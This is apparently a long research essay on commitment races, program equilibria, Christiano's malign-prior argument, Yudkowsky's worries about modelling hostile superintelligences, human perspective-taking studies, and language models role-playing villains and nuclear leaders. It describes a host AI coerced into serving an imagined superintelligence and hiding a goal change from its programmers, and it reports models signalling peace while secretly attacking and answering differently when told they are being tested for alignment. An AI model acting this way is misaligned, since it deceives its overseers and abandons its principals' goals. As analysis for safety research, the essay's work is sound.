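Programs can also simulate each other, which Kovařík and colleagues mention as one route to cooperation. If each copies what the other would do, the simulations never end. To prevent this, each program can swerve immediately in a small share of cases and otherwise simulate the other program and copy the result. The chain of simulations eventually reaches an immediate swerve, which every program in the chain copies, so both drivers get 3. This works even if the programs are written differently, as long as both follow a rule of this kind.

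Letting players read each other's code makes the fair outcome possible but doesn't rule out the lopsided one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. For example, if one program always drives straight and the other always swerves, neither player can gain by replacing their own program.

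DiGiovanni and colleagues show that such programs can also fail to coordinate. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they disagree, both get 0. Each side may submit a program that always demands that side's favourite slot, because it believes the other's program will probably yield. If both do this, they fail to agree and get 0.

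They partly remedy this by adding a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what would happen if both played their default strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it; otherwise they keep their defaults. In the meeting example, both could move to the third slot. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a related idea, in which players agree to settle a conflict through a less harmful "token game".

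DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always prefer programs that can renegotiate, if they are certain that others won't punish them for it and if they choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without making another worse off. In chicken, that minimum is 1, which is better than a crash but worse than the 2 that each driver averages without any prediction.

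The proofs also assume that each side can read the other's real code. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an opponent could hand over fake code or change its program after sharing it. An adversary that wanted to make a false commitment would have good reason to do either.

### Refusing to model and refusing to respond

Some of Schelling's examples involve a person who doesn't receive a threat, and others involve a person who receives it but can't usefully comply. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, so a village that knew what the pirates wanted still had a strong reason not to pay. Voters can also know about a threat, but the secret ballot protects them because they can't prove how they voted, so nobody can make a punishment depend on their vote.

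In chicken, refusing to respond to an opponent works better than refusing to model it. If A has no model of B, and B knows this, they play the original game and A averages 2. An adaptable B swerves if A has a perfect model and is known to sometimes refuse to respond, so A gets 3. Against a B already committed to driving straight, this partial refusal averages about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for swerving half the time without predicting B's move. A policy of copying B's move also needs a forecast, because A can't reward a swerve it doesn't foresee.

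The case for ignorance is stronger when an agent can't trust itself to stick to its policy. If A would always give in once it saw that B was committed, A may do better not to look, provided that B knows A isn't looking. Kokotajlo's argument also gives an agent a reason to delay studying its adversaries until it has settled how it will respond to threats. Neither argument shows that a less detailed model is better in general.

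Giving A a less detailed model of B might not remove B's leverage. B wins because A correctly predicts that B will drive straight, and a very simple model may be enough to predict that. Detail matters more when A can't tell a real commitment from a bluff. If A can inspect B's code, A can ignore an empty threat, but B can also prove that a threat is real.

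## A hostile superintelligence inside an AI's own reasoning

In a commitment race, an agent can give in to an adversary that exists only in its own reasoning. To prevent this, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his Arbital article *Modeling distant superintelligences* that developers should keep an AI from thinking about alien civilisations that might contain a superintelligence, unless they are extremely confident in the AI's values and robustness.

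Yudkowsky knows of no task that requires a limited AI to think about aliens. He still expects a ban on such thinking to be hard to build, because a capable AI would naturally arrive at the subject itself, for example when working out why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

### Four routes to harm

Yudkowsky describes four thought experiments in which such a model could do harm. They differ in what the host, the AI that does the modelling, has to compute.

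A simulated adversary might gain influence over the AI running the simulation. The simulation would have to be detailed enough to have the adversary's goals and much of its skill. It would also need a way out, which the host AI could provide by acting on its output or by running it on software with a flaw it can exploit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a case in which the prediction itself is the way out. Researchers ask a predictive model for a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as it would appear a year from now. The model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI, and write what that AI would have published to manipulate its readers. A weaker model would get the details wrong, but the paper warns that its best guess could still be dangerous.

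The host AI might instead come to believe, without running any simulation, that a distant superintelligence controls its surroundings. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, considers an AI that tries to do what its programmers want, and identifies them as the cause of the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could make many copies of this AI, none of which can tell that it is a copy. If the AI believes there are 999,999 copies and that it is equally likely to be any of them or the original, it puts the chance of being the original at one in a million. It then concludes that the superintelligence is behind the keystrokes, and serves the superintelligence instead of its programmers.

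This problem arises only if an AI reasons about the causes of its experience and has goals that depend on its beliefs about those causes. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to choose as if their choices controlled its predictions of them. The immediate damage comes from the AI's own model of such a superintelligence, which would even prefer the AI to believe in copies that nobody had made.

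In the discussion below Arbital's copy of the article, one commenter argues that an AI wrongly convinced it was in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but hopes it would learn better after the first hundred. The reply is that the superintelligence might really make simulated copies of the AI, in which case most AIs with this belief would be right, and a process that corrects only false beliefs would not help.

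The third route is a threat. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. The host predicts that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the host adopts the same goal and hides the change from its own programmers. The threat harms the host only if the host believes it and complies, which would be an extreme form of leakage. As in the game of chicken, an adversary gains nothing by threatening a host that it knows will refuse. A threatener that exists only inside the host is also in a weak position, because the host can stop running it. The threat is more serious if the host believes that a real counterpart elsewhere would carry it out.

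The fourth route needs no further action by the host, because running a model detailed enough to suffer may already do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mindcrime. LessWrong's page on mindcrime explains that models of ordinary people raise the same worry, since the best model of a person may itself be a person. Some prediction methods run many versions of a system and keep those that match reality, so the number of victims could be enormous.

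*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) presents a simple argument that the ability to suffer is enough to make a being matter morally for its own sake. It leaves open how to measure an AI's suffering or count the AI systems at risk. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers digital minds largely hypothetical so far. It says current AI systems may matter morally for their own sake, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong or the systems satisfy them in a way that isn't obvious.

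### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on Arbital that he found the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that speculating about aliens would be the best way to build a powerful AI only if ordinary development were extremely slow, and he considered such slow development a dead end anyway. He also argued that an AI with enough computing power to simulate a superintelligence would probably think about how to think, so what matters is whether it judges its own robustness correctly, which developers have to ensure in any case. Finally, he expected AI researchers to dismiss the concern as crazy, and warned that if safety advocates raise such concerns without very solid arguments, nobody will listen when a real danger sounds crazy.

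Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of an AI whose preferences limit it to a fraction of what it could do. Developers who rely on that restraint have a problem if the AI contains a smaller mind that is hostile and unrestrained. He agreed that he wouldn't make this a high priority to explain to people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

His answer explains why a smaller mind could endanger a large, safe host, but not why a restrained AI would run such a mind when no known task requires it.

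### A predictor that considers every program

In 2016, Christiano made a related argument in which nobody has to decide to think about aliens. It concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where x is a string of bits, and the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 100 bits that continues with 1 and one of 103 bits that continues with 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9, or 89%.

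*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out two proofs about such predictors. The first applies to any weighted mixture of predictors and measures error in bits. Giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens adds one bit of error, and giving it 1/4 adds two. If a predictor has a weight of 2^(−100) in the mixture, the mixture's total error can never exceed that predictor's by more than 100 bits, whatever the data.

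The second proof shows that no predictor a computer can run will learn every pattern a computer can generate. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which every bit is one the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less, so the predictor never learns the pattern. The universal prior avoids this problem only because no computer can calculate it exactly.

Everything about hostile agents, by contrast, is a thought experiment. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lays out Christiano's argument in roughly these steps:

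1. Some very short programs describe a whole universe with simple laws. The prior counts a program's length but ignores how long it runs, so simulating a universe carries no penalty.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and gain control of their surroundings.
3. They realise that a program might simulate their universe and read bits from some part of it, and that this gives them influence over anyone who uses the universal prior.
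4. They work out what data such a user is likely to see, and make the part that the program reads reproduce those data. The program predicts well and keeps its weight.
5. When the user faces an important decision, they change the bits to bring about the outcome they want.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a user who wants to know today what a person would write after thinking in a sealed room for a year.

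An honest program has to describe the laws of our universe and then locate one particular sensor in it, which takes many bits. The agents' program only has to describe their universe and a rule for reading bits from it, because the agents find the sensor themselves. Xu estimates that a universe based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, would take about 16 bytes to describe, including the starting pattern and the reading rule.

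The agents can also concentrate on users they have a good chance of influencing. The prior depends on the programming language the user measures program length in, a weakness that *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also discusses. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users have a language that suits a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If so, ignoring all other users and decisions would give the agents an advantage equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. The whole argument depends on whether the agents' program is about as short as the honest one.

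### Why the argument might fail

Commenters disagree about whether the limit on total error protects the user. Suppose the agents' programs hold 99.9% of the weight and make a false prediction with complete certainty. The user then gives the truth a probability of 0.1%, which adds about 10 bits of error. A limit of 100 bits allows ten such errors, and the proof doesn't rule out their occurring in the most important decisions. However, a false prediction reduces the weight of every program that made it to zero, so each group of agents can do this only once.

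Another objection is that a hidden agenda makes a program longer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor without goals of its own, calculates that ten extra bits would divide a hypothesis's weight by 1,024. It adds that the agenda would make the predictions worse. Xu had already replied that nobody needs to write the agenda into the program, because the agents develop it while the program runs. The objection is stronger for the 2025 paper's own design, where hypotheses consist of simple links between causes and effects, and describing an agent would take extra bits. Even so, the paper calls for more research into the threat.

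The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that the agents live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it, even though they could influence its predictions. They could simulate users of a practical approximation, but a practical method has to finish its calculations, so it would favour fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow, so the agents couldn't influence that method's predictions.

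One commenter replied that an expert can manipulate a government's choice of advisers without building a copy of the government, so approximate knowledge may be enough for the agents too. Nostalgebraist answered that some approximations behave completely differently from the ideal, however close they come to it, and that nobody had shown that this case avoids that problem.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues, in a review below Xu's article, that the risk doesn't depend on the universal prior. She thinks any sufficiently powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI could estimate what kinds of civilisation run simulations, and why, without simulating any of them. Matolcsi (2024) gives an example in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humans ask an honest AI whether, in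 ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in. The AI decides that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence AIs like it, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of having given in.

Matolcsi's main remedy is to weight each possibility by its stakes. If there are a thousand simulated AIs for every real one, but the real AI's decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one's, the real case should count a thousand times as much as all the simulations together. He doubts that any of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

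In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes going from rejecting the argument to seeing no obvious logical flaw in it. The universal prior does not include the assumption that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting, so the sensor's location is surprising under the prior and needs explaining. The agents' program can explain it. But their universe has to be simple and produce intelligence fairly early, because a very late date might take too many bits to specify. They also need vast computing power and a strong interest in other universes. Their program loses weight over time as interventions fail to appear. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably harmless in practice.

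A commenter on his post suggested that an agent could refuse to be swayed, so that the simulators had no reason to try. This is the same answer as in chicken, where a driver knows that the opponent is making a threat. Another commenter objected that an agent with a corrupted prior can't tell which beliefs to refuse, because they all seem to be ordinary beliefs about the world.

### Limiting what an AI can model

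Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* proposes an AI that can't model minds in more detail than the kinds of models its developers have approved. A genie here is an AI that carries out assigned tasks, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. For the company network attacked by hackers, the limit might allow a tally of past break-ins and a fitted formula, but forbid an AI that plays the attacker.

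Arbital describes two designs. The first is an AI that may modify itself but notices when a question is turning into one about a mind, and passes it to an approved model. It would have to recognise people even when they appear indirectly, as in a forecast of electricity demand, which depends on when people cook dinner. The second is an AI that avoids modelling distant civilisations. These might be easier to exclude, because nobody can see any and leaving them out shouldn't distort the rest of the AI's picture of the world.

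This design also needs a test that can clear a program as definitely not a person. The test may return "don't know" too often, but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that cleared only a program that returns zero would be safe but useless. The hard part is clearing complex programs too, including acceptable models of people. LessWrong describes Yudkowsky as pessimistic about finding such a test in time. The AI would also have to keep the restrictions in place whenever it modified itself.

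The second design is an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its developers understand, and has little ability to model people or superintelligences. Human monitors approve each new subject it works on, and they could not keep up if it proposed a new subject every second. They also have to detect any model of a mind that the AI builds outside the approved subjects.

Either AI might still be excellent at engineering, but it would understand little about psychology, its programmers or itself, so it could do less to help people work out what they want from AI. It would also have only coarse models of its adversaries. That might have done little harm in the patrol experiments, where a formula with three weights was enough, but it could do much more harm against an adversary that studies the AI in return.

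Christiano thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that more urgent problems should come first. In Arbital's discussion of simulated copies, he also called it "pretty futile" to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. That point has become stronger since, because developers train language models on web text, which includes Yudkowsky's warning.

### Whether prediction requires running the mind

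Sterkenburg's second proof shows that a superior adversary able to run the host's predictor could always choose a move that the host thought no more likely than the alternative. A distant superintelligence might have enough computing power to do this. If a mind simulated inside the host had to simulate the host's whole prediction process, it would not have enough, because that process includes simulating the mind itself. The proof doesn't show that every choice is hard to predict. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver can foresee the opponent's move without simulating the opponent's thoughts.

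The host can therefore predict an adversary without simulating it, and the four routes depend on simulation to different degrees. The host can believe in simulated copies or give in to a threat because of a general argument about what superintelligences want, so a ban on detailed simulations would not prevent either. The ban would reduce the danger of creating a being that suffers, as long as the approved models are too simple to feel anything. It would only partly prevent a simulated mind from gaining influence, because a manipulative text could work even if the host produced it by rough guesswork.

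Running a mind also doesn't automatically give it a way to act. Unless the software has a flaw, the simulation changes nothing else in the host until the host uses the result. If the host reads only whether an adversary would attack, the simulated mind can at most change that answer, but it could do much more harm if the host reads its plans or runs its code. In Christiano's argument, the agents don't need a software flaw because the user has already decided to act on the predictions.

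Even a narrow answer can be unsafe. Matolcsi's AI only had to compare two probabilities, but its answer determined whether humanity gave in to the aliens. Developers can test some of this on language models that play hostile characters, where the channel is the text the model writes.

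## People who imagine another mind from the inside

People often predict what an opponent will do by imagining themselves in the opponent's place. Philosophers have long debated how this works, and psychologists have tested whether it changes the person doing it.

### Theory, simulation and quarantine

One account holds that people predict each other with a rough theory of behaviour. The defender of a company network, for example, may believe that thieves go for whatever is valuable and poorly guarded. If she learns that an attacker who wants customer records thinks one server is unguarded, she can infer that the attacker will try that server.

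The rival account is simulation theory, in which the defender enacts the attacker. She pretends to want the records and to know only what the attacker knows, and then decides what she would do. Her own decision-making produces the forecast, so she needs no general rules about thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* traces the idea back to David Hume and Adam Smith, and dates its modern form to two papers that Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published in 1986. People may well use both methods, since the defender has to know something about thieves to decide what to pretend.

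If the defender knows that the unguarded server is a decoy and lets that knowledge into her simulation of the attacker, she will wrongly predict that the attacker will avoid the server. The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses the term "quarantine" for keeping one's own beliefs and desires out of the simulation. The defender also has to keep the attacker's imagined beliefs and desires out of her own decisions, so that simulating a wish to steal the records doesn't make her want to steal them.

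The classic errors come from projecting oneself onto others. People tend to assume that others know what they know and share their attitudes. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* calls this egocentric bias and explains it as a failure to adjust one's own perspective far enough. The bias makes the prediction wrong but doesn't change the predictor's own values. Practice can help, at least with simple tasks. According to *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, people who practise seeing things from other viewpoints can lose the bias in their manual responses.

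### Moving towards the person imagined

Leakage would be a failure in the opposite direction, from other to self. Some of it happens during the prediction itself. In *Self-Regulation via neural simulation*, Gilead, Boccagno and colleagues asked participants to predict the emotional responses of two people, one more prone to negative feelings than the other. The participants' own reactions and brain activity came to resemble the feelings they attributed to each person.

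Meyer and colleagues tested whether a change remains after people stop imagining someone else. Participants rated themselves before and after imagining the other person, and the researchers measured the gap between these self-ratings and the participants' ratings of that person. The table shows four of their eight studies.

| What participants rated | Whom or what they imagined | Gap before | Gap after | Shift |
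|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in remembered events | A similar friend | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| | The average American | 22.9 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Personality traits | A similar friend | 15.8 | 13.9 | 1.9 |
| | Walter Cronkite, a news anchor | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| Physical traits | A similar friend | 21.7 | 19.5 | 2.2 |
| | The Empire State Building | 34.9 | 34.0 | 0.9 |
| Feelings in remembered events | A person they liked | 14.0 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
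| | A person they disliked | 20.1 | 19.2 | 0.9 |

The shifts are small. Participants answered on an unnumbered slider, which later studies by the same group scored from 1 to 100. The 2-point shift towards a friend in the first row is about a third of the standard deviation between participants.

After judging how "clean" or "symmetrical" the Empire State Building was, people rated their own bodies as slightly more like it. A building has no mind to simulate, so a shift of about 1 point can occur without imagining one. Meyer and colleagues suggest that because participants rated themselves first, they may have kept that self-knowledge in mind while rating the building.

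A simpler explanation for all the shifts is anchoring, in which any number a person has just considered pulls their next answer towards it. To test this, the researchers had 168 people read about a stranger. For half of 28 events, participants imagined how the stranger had felt. For the other half, they clicked on a made-up rating presented as the stranger's. The gap fell from 10.5 to 8.9 for the events they imagined and rose from 10.5 to 11.5 for the others. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only when people generate the other person's response themselves.

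This test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers created each made-up rating by moving a set distance up or down from the participant's own first rating. If that distance is 5 points and the participant's second rating differs from the first by 12 points for unrelated reasons, the gap between the second rating and the made-up one is either 7 or 17, which averages 12. Ordinary inconsistency can therefore widen the average gap for these events but can't narrow it, which could hide a modest anchoring effect.

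*Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) gives better evidence that the effect is more than anchoring. When people judged how "compassionate" a friend was, their ratings of how "kind" they themselves were moved towards the friend's. The shift was as large as when both ratings used the same word, and about as large when English-Spanish bilinguals rated themselves in one language and the friend in the other. Judging whether a friend was "clean-shaven" had no effect on how funny people rated themselves. The shift therefore seems to depend on the meaning of what people imagined.

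### How long the change lasts

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues also varied the delay before the second self-rating, using a different group of people each time. The shift was 1.7 points immediately, 0.65 after 24 hours and 0.3 after 48 hours. They call the change durable because it was still statistically detectable at 48 hours, but by then it had shrunk by more than four fifths and was detectable only when they combined the results for the friend and the average American.

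The earlier evidence on duration is mixed. In one of Meyer and colleagues' studies, the gap was 0.7 points smaller after a day, but fewer than half the participants came back for the second session. Meyer and colleagues describe a repeat with 256 people as another success, but the averages they give show the gap growing from 11.6 to 12.3. They may have swapped the two numbers.

### Speaking and acting as someone else

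Imagining another person's feelings is a mild form of enactment. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King tested a stronger form. They had students give short talks arguing for assigned positions, on subjects such as how television would affect the number of cinemas, while other students listened. On two of the three subjects, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the assigned position than the listeners' did. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud. Both results fit Meyer and colleagues' view that producing the content oneself matters.

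Later psychologists explained such changes by cognitive dissonance. They thought people who freely argue against their own view feel uncomfortable, and change the view to match what they argued. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Among participants asked to write an essay against their own view, those who felt free to refuse changed their view no more than those who felt they had little choice, so the study didn't support this explanation. But both groups ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing a case does seem to shift opinions, though the reason is unclear.

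Some experiments measure behaviour instead of opinions. *Exercising With Embodied Young Avatars* describes one in which people given tall bodies in virtual reality later negotiated more aggressively face to face than people given short ones. It also cites a meta-analysis of 46 studies, which found that people acted in line with the avatars researchers assigned them, with small to medium effects. One proposed explanation is priming, in which a cue brings related ideas to mind and those ideas influence behaviour. That is a reason for caution, because *Younger and Older Adults’ Cognitive and Physical Functioning in a Virtual Reality* notes a controversy over whether well-known priming experiments replicate, including one in which words about old age made people walk more slowly.

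Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 actors trained at a Canadian university in a method that stresses identifying with the character. The actors silently answered questions such as whether they would go to a party without an invitation. They answered as themselves, on behalf of a close friend, as themselves with a British accent, and as Romeo or Juliet. They took about a minute to get into character and, on average, rated how fully they had done so at 7.5 out of 10.

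When the actors answered in character, parts of the front of the brain that researchers associate with thinking about oneself were less active than when they answered as themselves. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may represent a "loss of self". But a similar, weaker pattern appeared when the actors gave their own answers in a British accent, so the pattern doesn't show that a character had taken over. It might even be a sign of successful quarantine, since an actor playing Romeo has to keep his own preferences out of the answers. An area towards the back of the brain was more active in character than in any other condition. Brown and colleagues connect this with the "split consciousness" that acting theorists describe, in which the actor is both himself and the character.

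The study can't show whether any of this outlasts the performance, because the researchers didn't measure whether the actors had changed after they left the role. Some of the difference in brain activity could also come from the actors having to make up Romeo's answers when they already knew their own. Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, reports that researchers, including Brown, are now replicating the experiment. She also describes a study in which actors wore brain sensors while rehearsing *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Areas involved in telling self from other responded less to the actors' own names during rehearsal than during control tasks such as reading a prologue out of character. That fits the idea of a suppressed self, but actors absorbed in a scene might simply pay less attention to their names.

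### Disliked people and enemies

None of these experiments asked people to imagine an enemy. The last study in the table came closest. In it, 401 people imagined two acquaintances who were unlike them, one they liked and one they disliked. They moved towards both, but about half as far towards the disliked one. That shift was no larger than the one towards the Empire State Building, although the two studies measured different things. The participants also didn't have to outwit the disliked person or imagine that person doing anything hostile.

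Low similarity, rather than dislike, may have reduced the shift. Participants rated their similarity to the liked person at 54 out of 100 and to the disliked person at 16, even though the researchers had asked them for two people different from themselves. Liking and similarity went together so closely that the study can't separate their effects.

The evidence on similarity is inconsistent. Meyer and colleagues found larger shifts towards similar people in most of their immediate tests, but Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found equal shifts towards a friend and the average American. Most participants in those later tests lived outside the United States, so the comparison with the average American is harder to interpret. Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*, again found larger shifts towards similar people.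 They also found smaller shifts in older adults, who are less likely to draw on knowledge of themselves when they imagine others. Diana Tamir co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

If Schneider and colleagues are right that self-knowledge drives the effect, an adversary who seems alien should change the imaginer less. But simulation probably also predicts such an adversary less accurately, because the imaginer has less relevant experience. Simulation would then be both most accurate and most risky with an opponent who thinks much like the imaginer. *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity* cites a finding consistent with this, that people more often confuse their own actions with those of someone from their own group than with an outsider's.

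These studies also did not test first-person framing. Participants answered questions about how "Claire" would feel, and nobody compared this with answering as Claire. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues propose varying the perspective from which people recall their own memories, which is a different comparison. The improvised talks suggest that speaking in the first person could matter, but those students were defending a position rather than playing a person.

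These participants imagined another person once, but someone who studies an adversary for a living may imagine the same person every day. The measured shifts allow a rough estimate of the effect of repetition. If each day's imagining adds 1.7 points, and each addition fades to 0.65 points after one day and 0.3 after two, then keeps shrinking at a similar rate, the total would level off at about 3 points out of 100. The effect could be larger if repetition also slowed the fading, and Rubin-McGregor and colleagues suggest that a change in self-knowledge may need reinforcement to become permanent.

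## Language models that play villains: how faithful the imitation is

A defender can tell a language model to play the attacker and question it for hours. This takes much longer than rating how a friend would feel, so if enacting someone else changes whoever does it, the effect could matter more here. But the exercise is only worth doing if the model behaves as the attacker would.

### Villains who shout instead of scheming

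*Too Good to be Bad* tested 18 language models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels run from Level 1, which includes Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, to Level 4, which includes Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic young king in *Game of Thrones*. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and had it continue the story.

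Other language models then listed each point where the performance contradicted the character's traits, and rated its seriousness from 1 to 5. The character's score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the highest one and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term allows for the extra chances to slip in a long part. A character who speaks six times, with one contradiction rated 3 and another rated 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

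| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, is between Levels 2 and 3, where characters begin to put their own interests first. The further drop from selfishness to malice is only 0.09. This is a problem for defenders because many real adversaries are closer to egoists than to villains. For example, a ransomware gang harms its victims mainly to make money.

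Scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains, about as much as one extra contradiction of the mildest kind would deduct. A character who spoke four fewer times would lose as much from the score's last term alone. But the pattern appeared whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character, and letting models reason before they answered did not improve their villains.

One failure involved a scene from a fantasy novel in which Maeve, a master manipulator, changes her shape to seduce a paranoid king and get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened to send her back in pieces. She also gave away the location of a key, which she should have used to bargain, and he revealed a family secret.

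The researchers blame safety training, which they think discourages deceptive language more than open aggression. They cite the Claude models, which ranked only 10th to 16th as villains although they were near the top of a general chatbot ranking. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came last, and the researchers do not single those two out for strong safety training. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would test this explanation better. Villains may also be harder to play than other characters, and a comparison with human actors or writers could show whether they are.

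The scoring has weaknesses too. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the characters' moral levels and was also one of the models tested. The paper reports no check of the raters against human readers, and a model that can't write subtle manipulation may not recognise it either. It might give a low score to a villain who hides a plan behind politeness. The raters also judged whether Maeve seemed manipulative, not whether her manipulation would have worked.

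For a defender, the second question matters more. Suppose a real attacker would spend weeks posing as a supplier before asking for anything, but the role-playing model makes threats on the first day. The defender's staff would learn to handle threats but remain unprepared for the fake supplier. Repeating the exercise a thousand times would make the forecast more stable without bringing it closer to the real attacker's behavior. A poker program's model of an opponent could become more reliable as the program recorded more of that opponent's play, but each repetition of a role-play adds data only about the language model.

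### Simulated leaders in war games

Models can be much more ruthless in other settings. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its action in private. The models sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure.

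These leaders don't resemble the clumsy villains of the story scenes, perhaps because the game made deception easier. Models chose a public signal and a private action separately, so they could deceive an opponent just by giving two different answers. A model playing Maeve has to invent a lie and sustain it in conversation. The models' results also varied greatly depending on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models but won 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline.

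Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts playing through a fictional crisis between the United States and China with language models simulating teams of players in the same game. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that also depended on which model was used. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to capture meaningful differences between opponents. The models are now old, and the experts were only stand-ins for real leaders.

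Models can err toward either restraint or aggression. In the simulated story worlds of *ANIMASK*, they were more restrained than their characters would have been, but in this crisis they were more aggressive than experts. A defender therefore can't correct a role-play by assuming that the real adversary will be somewhat harsher. League and Dawson (2026), who simulated a nuclear crisis between two AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

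Adding one sentence to a prompt can change how a language model plays a leader. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The models rated their willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 situations, which varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success originally had the largest effect on 17 models' answers, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12.

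The sentence contained no information about the leader, the enemy or the war. A planner using these models to forecast a foreign government's decision would get a different forecast depending on how much the request sounded like a safety test. The leader in Chupilkin's experiment had no name or country, so the results can't show which of the two averages is more realistic.

The organisers of a war game can reduce this freedom by setting some of the adversary's priorities themselves. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI system playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The organisers combined an off-the-shelf system with a weighted model of Russia's strategic priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation, to test whether it could credibly simulate a state. Credibility is an easier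 standard than accuracy, because an attaché can judge whether a move looks Russian but can't check what Russia would have done.

A stand-in also needs roughly the adversary's level of skill. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that instructions could bring o3's judgements of games close to those of game theory, but that making GPT-5 simulate a novice was harder. A defender whose attackers are mostly amateurs might therefore rehearse against an opponent who is too skilled. A stand-in may also be too weak. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent built on a language model won 63% of its war games against one demonstration opponent and 19% against another, averaged over 16 scenarios.

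### Characters that fade

An imitation that starts well may not last through a long exercise. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models eight characters to play, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, while others were requests for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers then asked the models the same test questions after conversations of ten different lengths.

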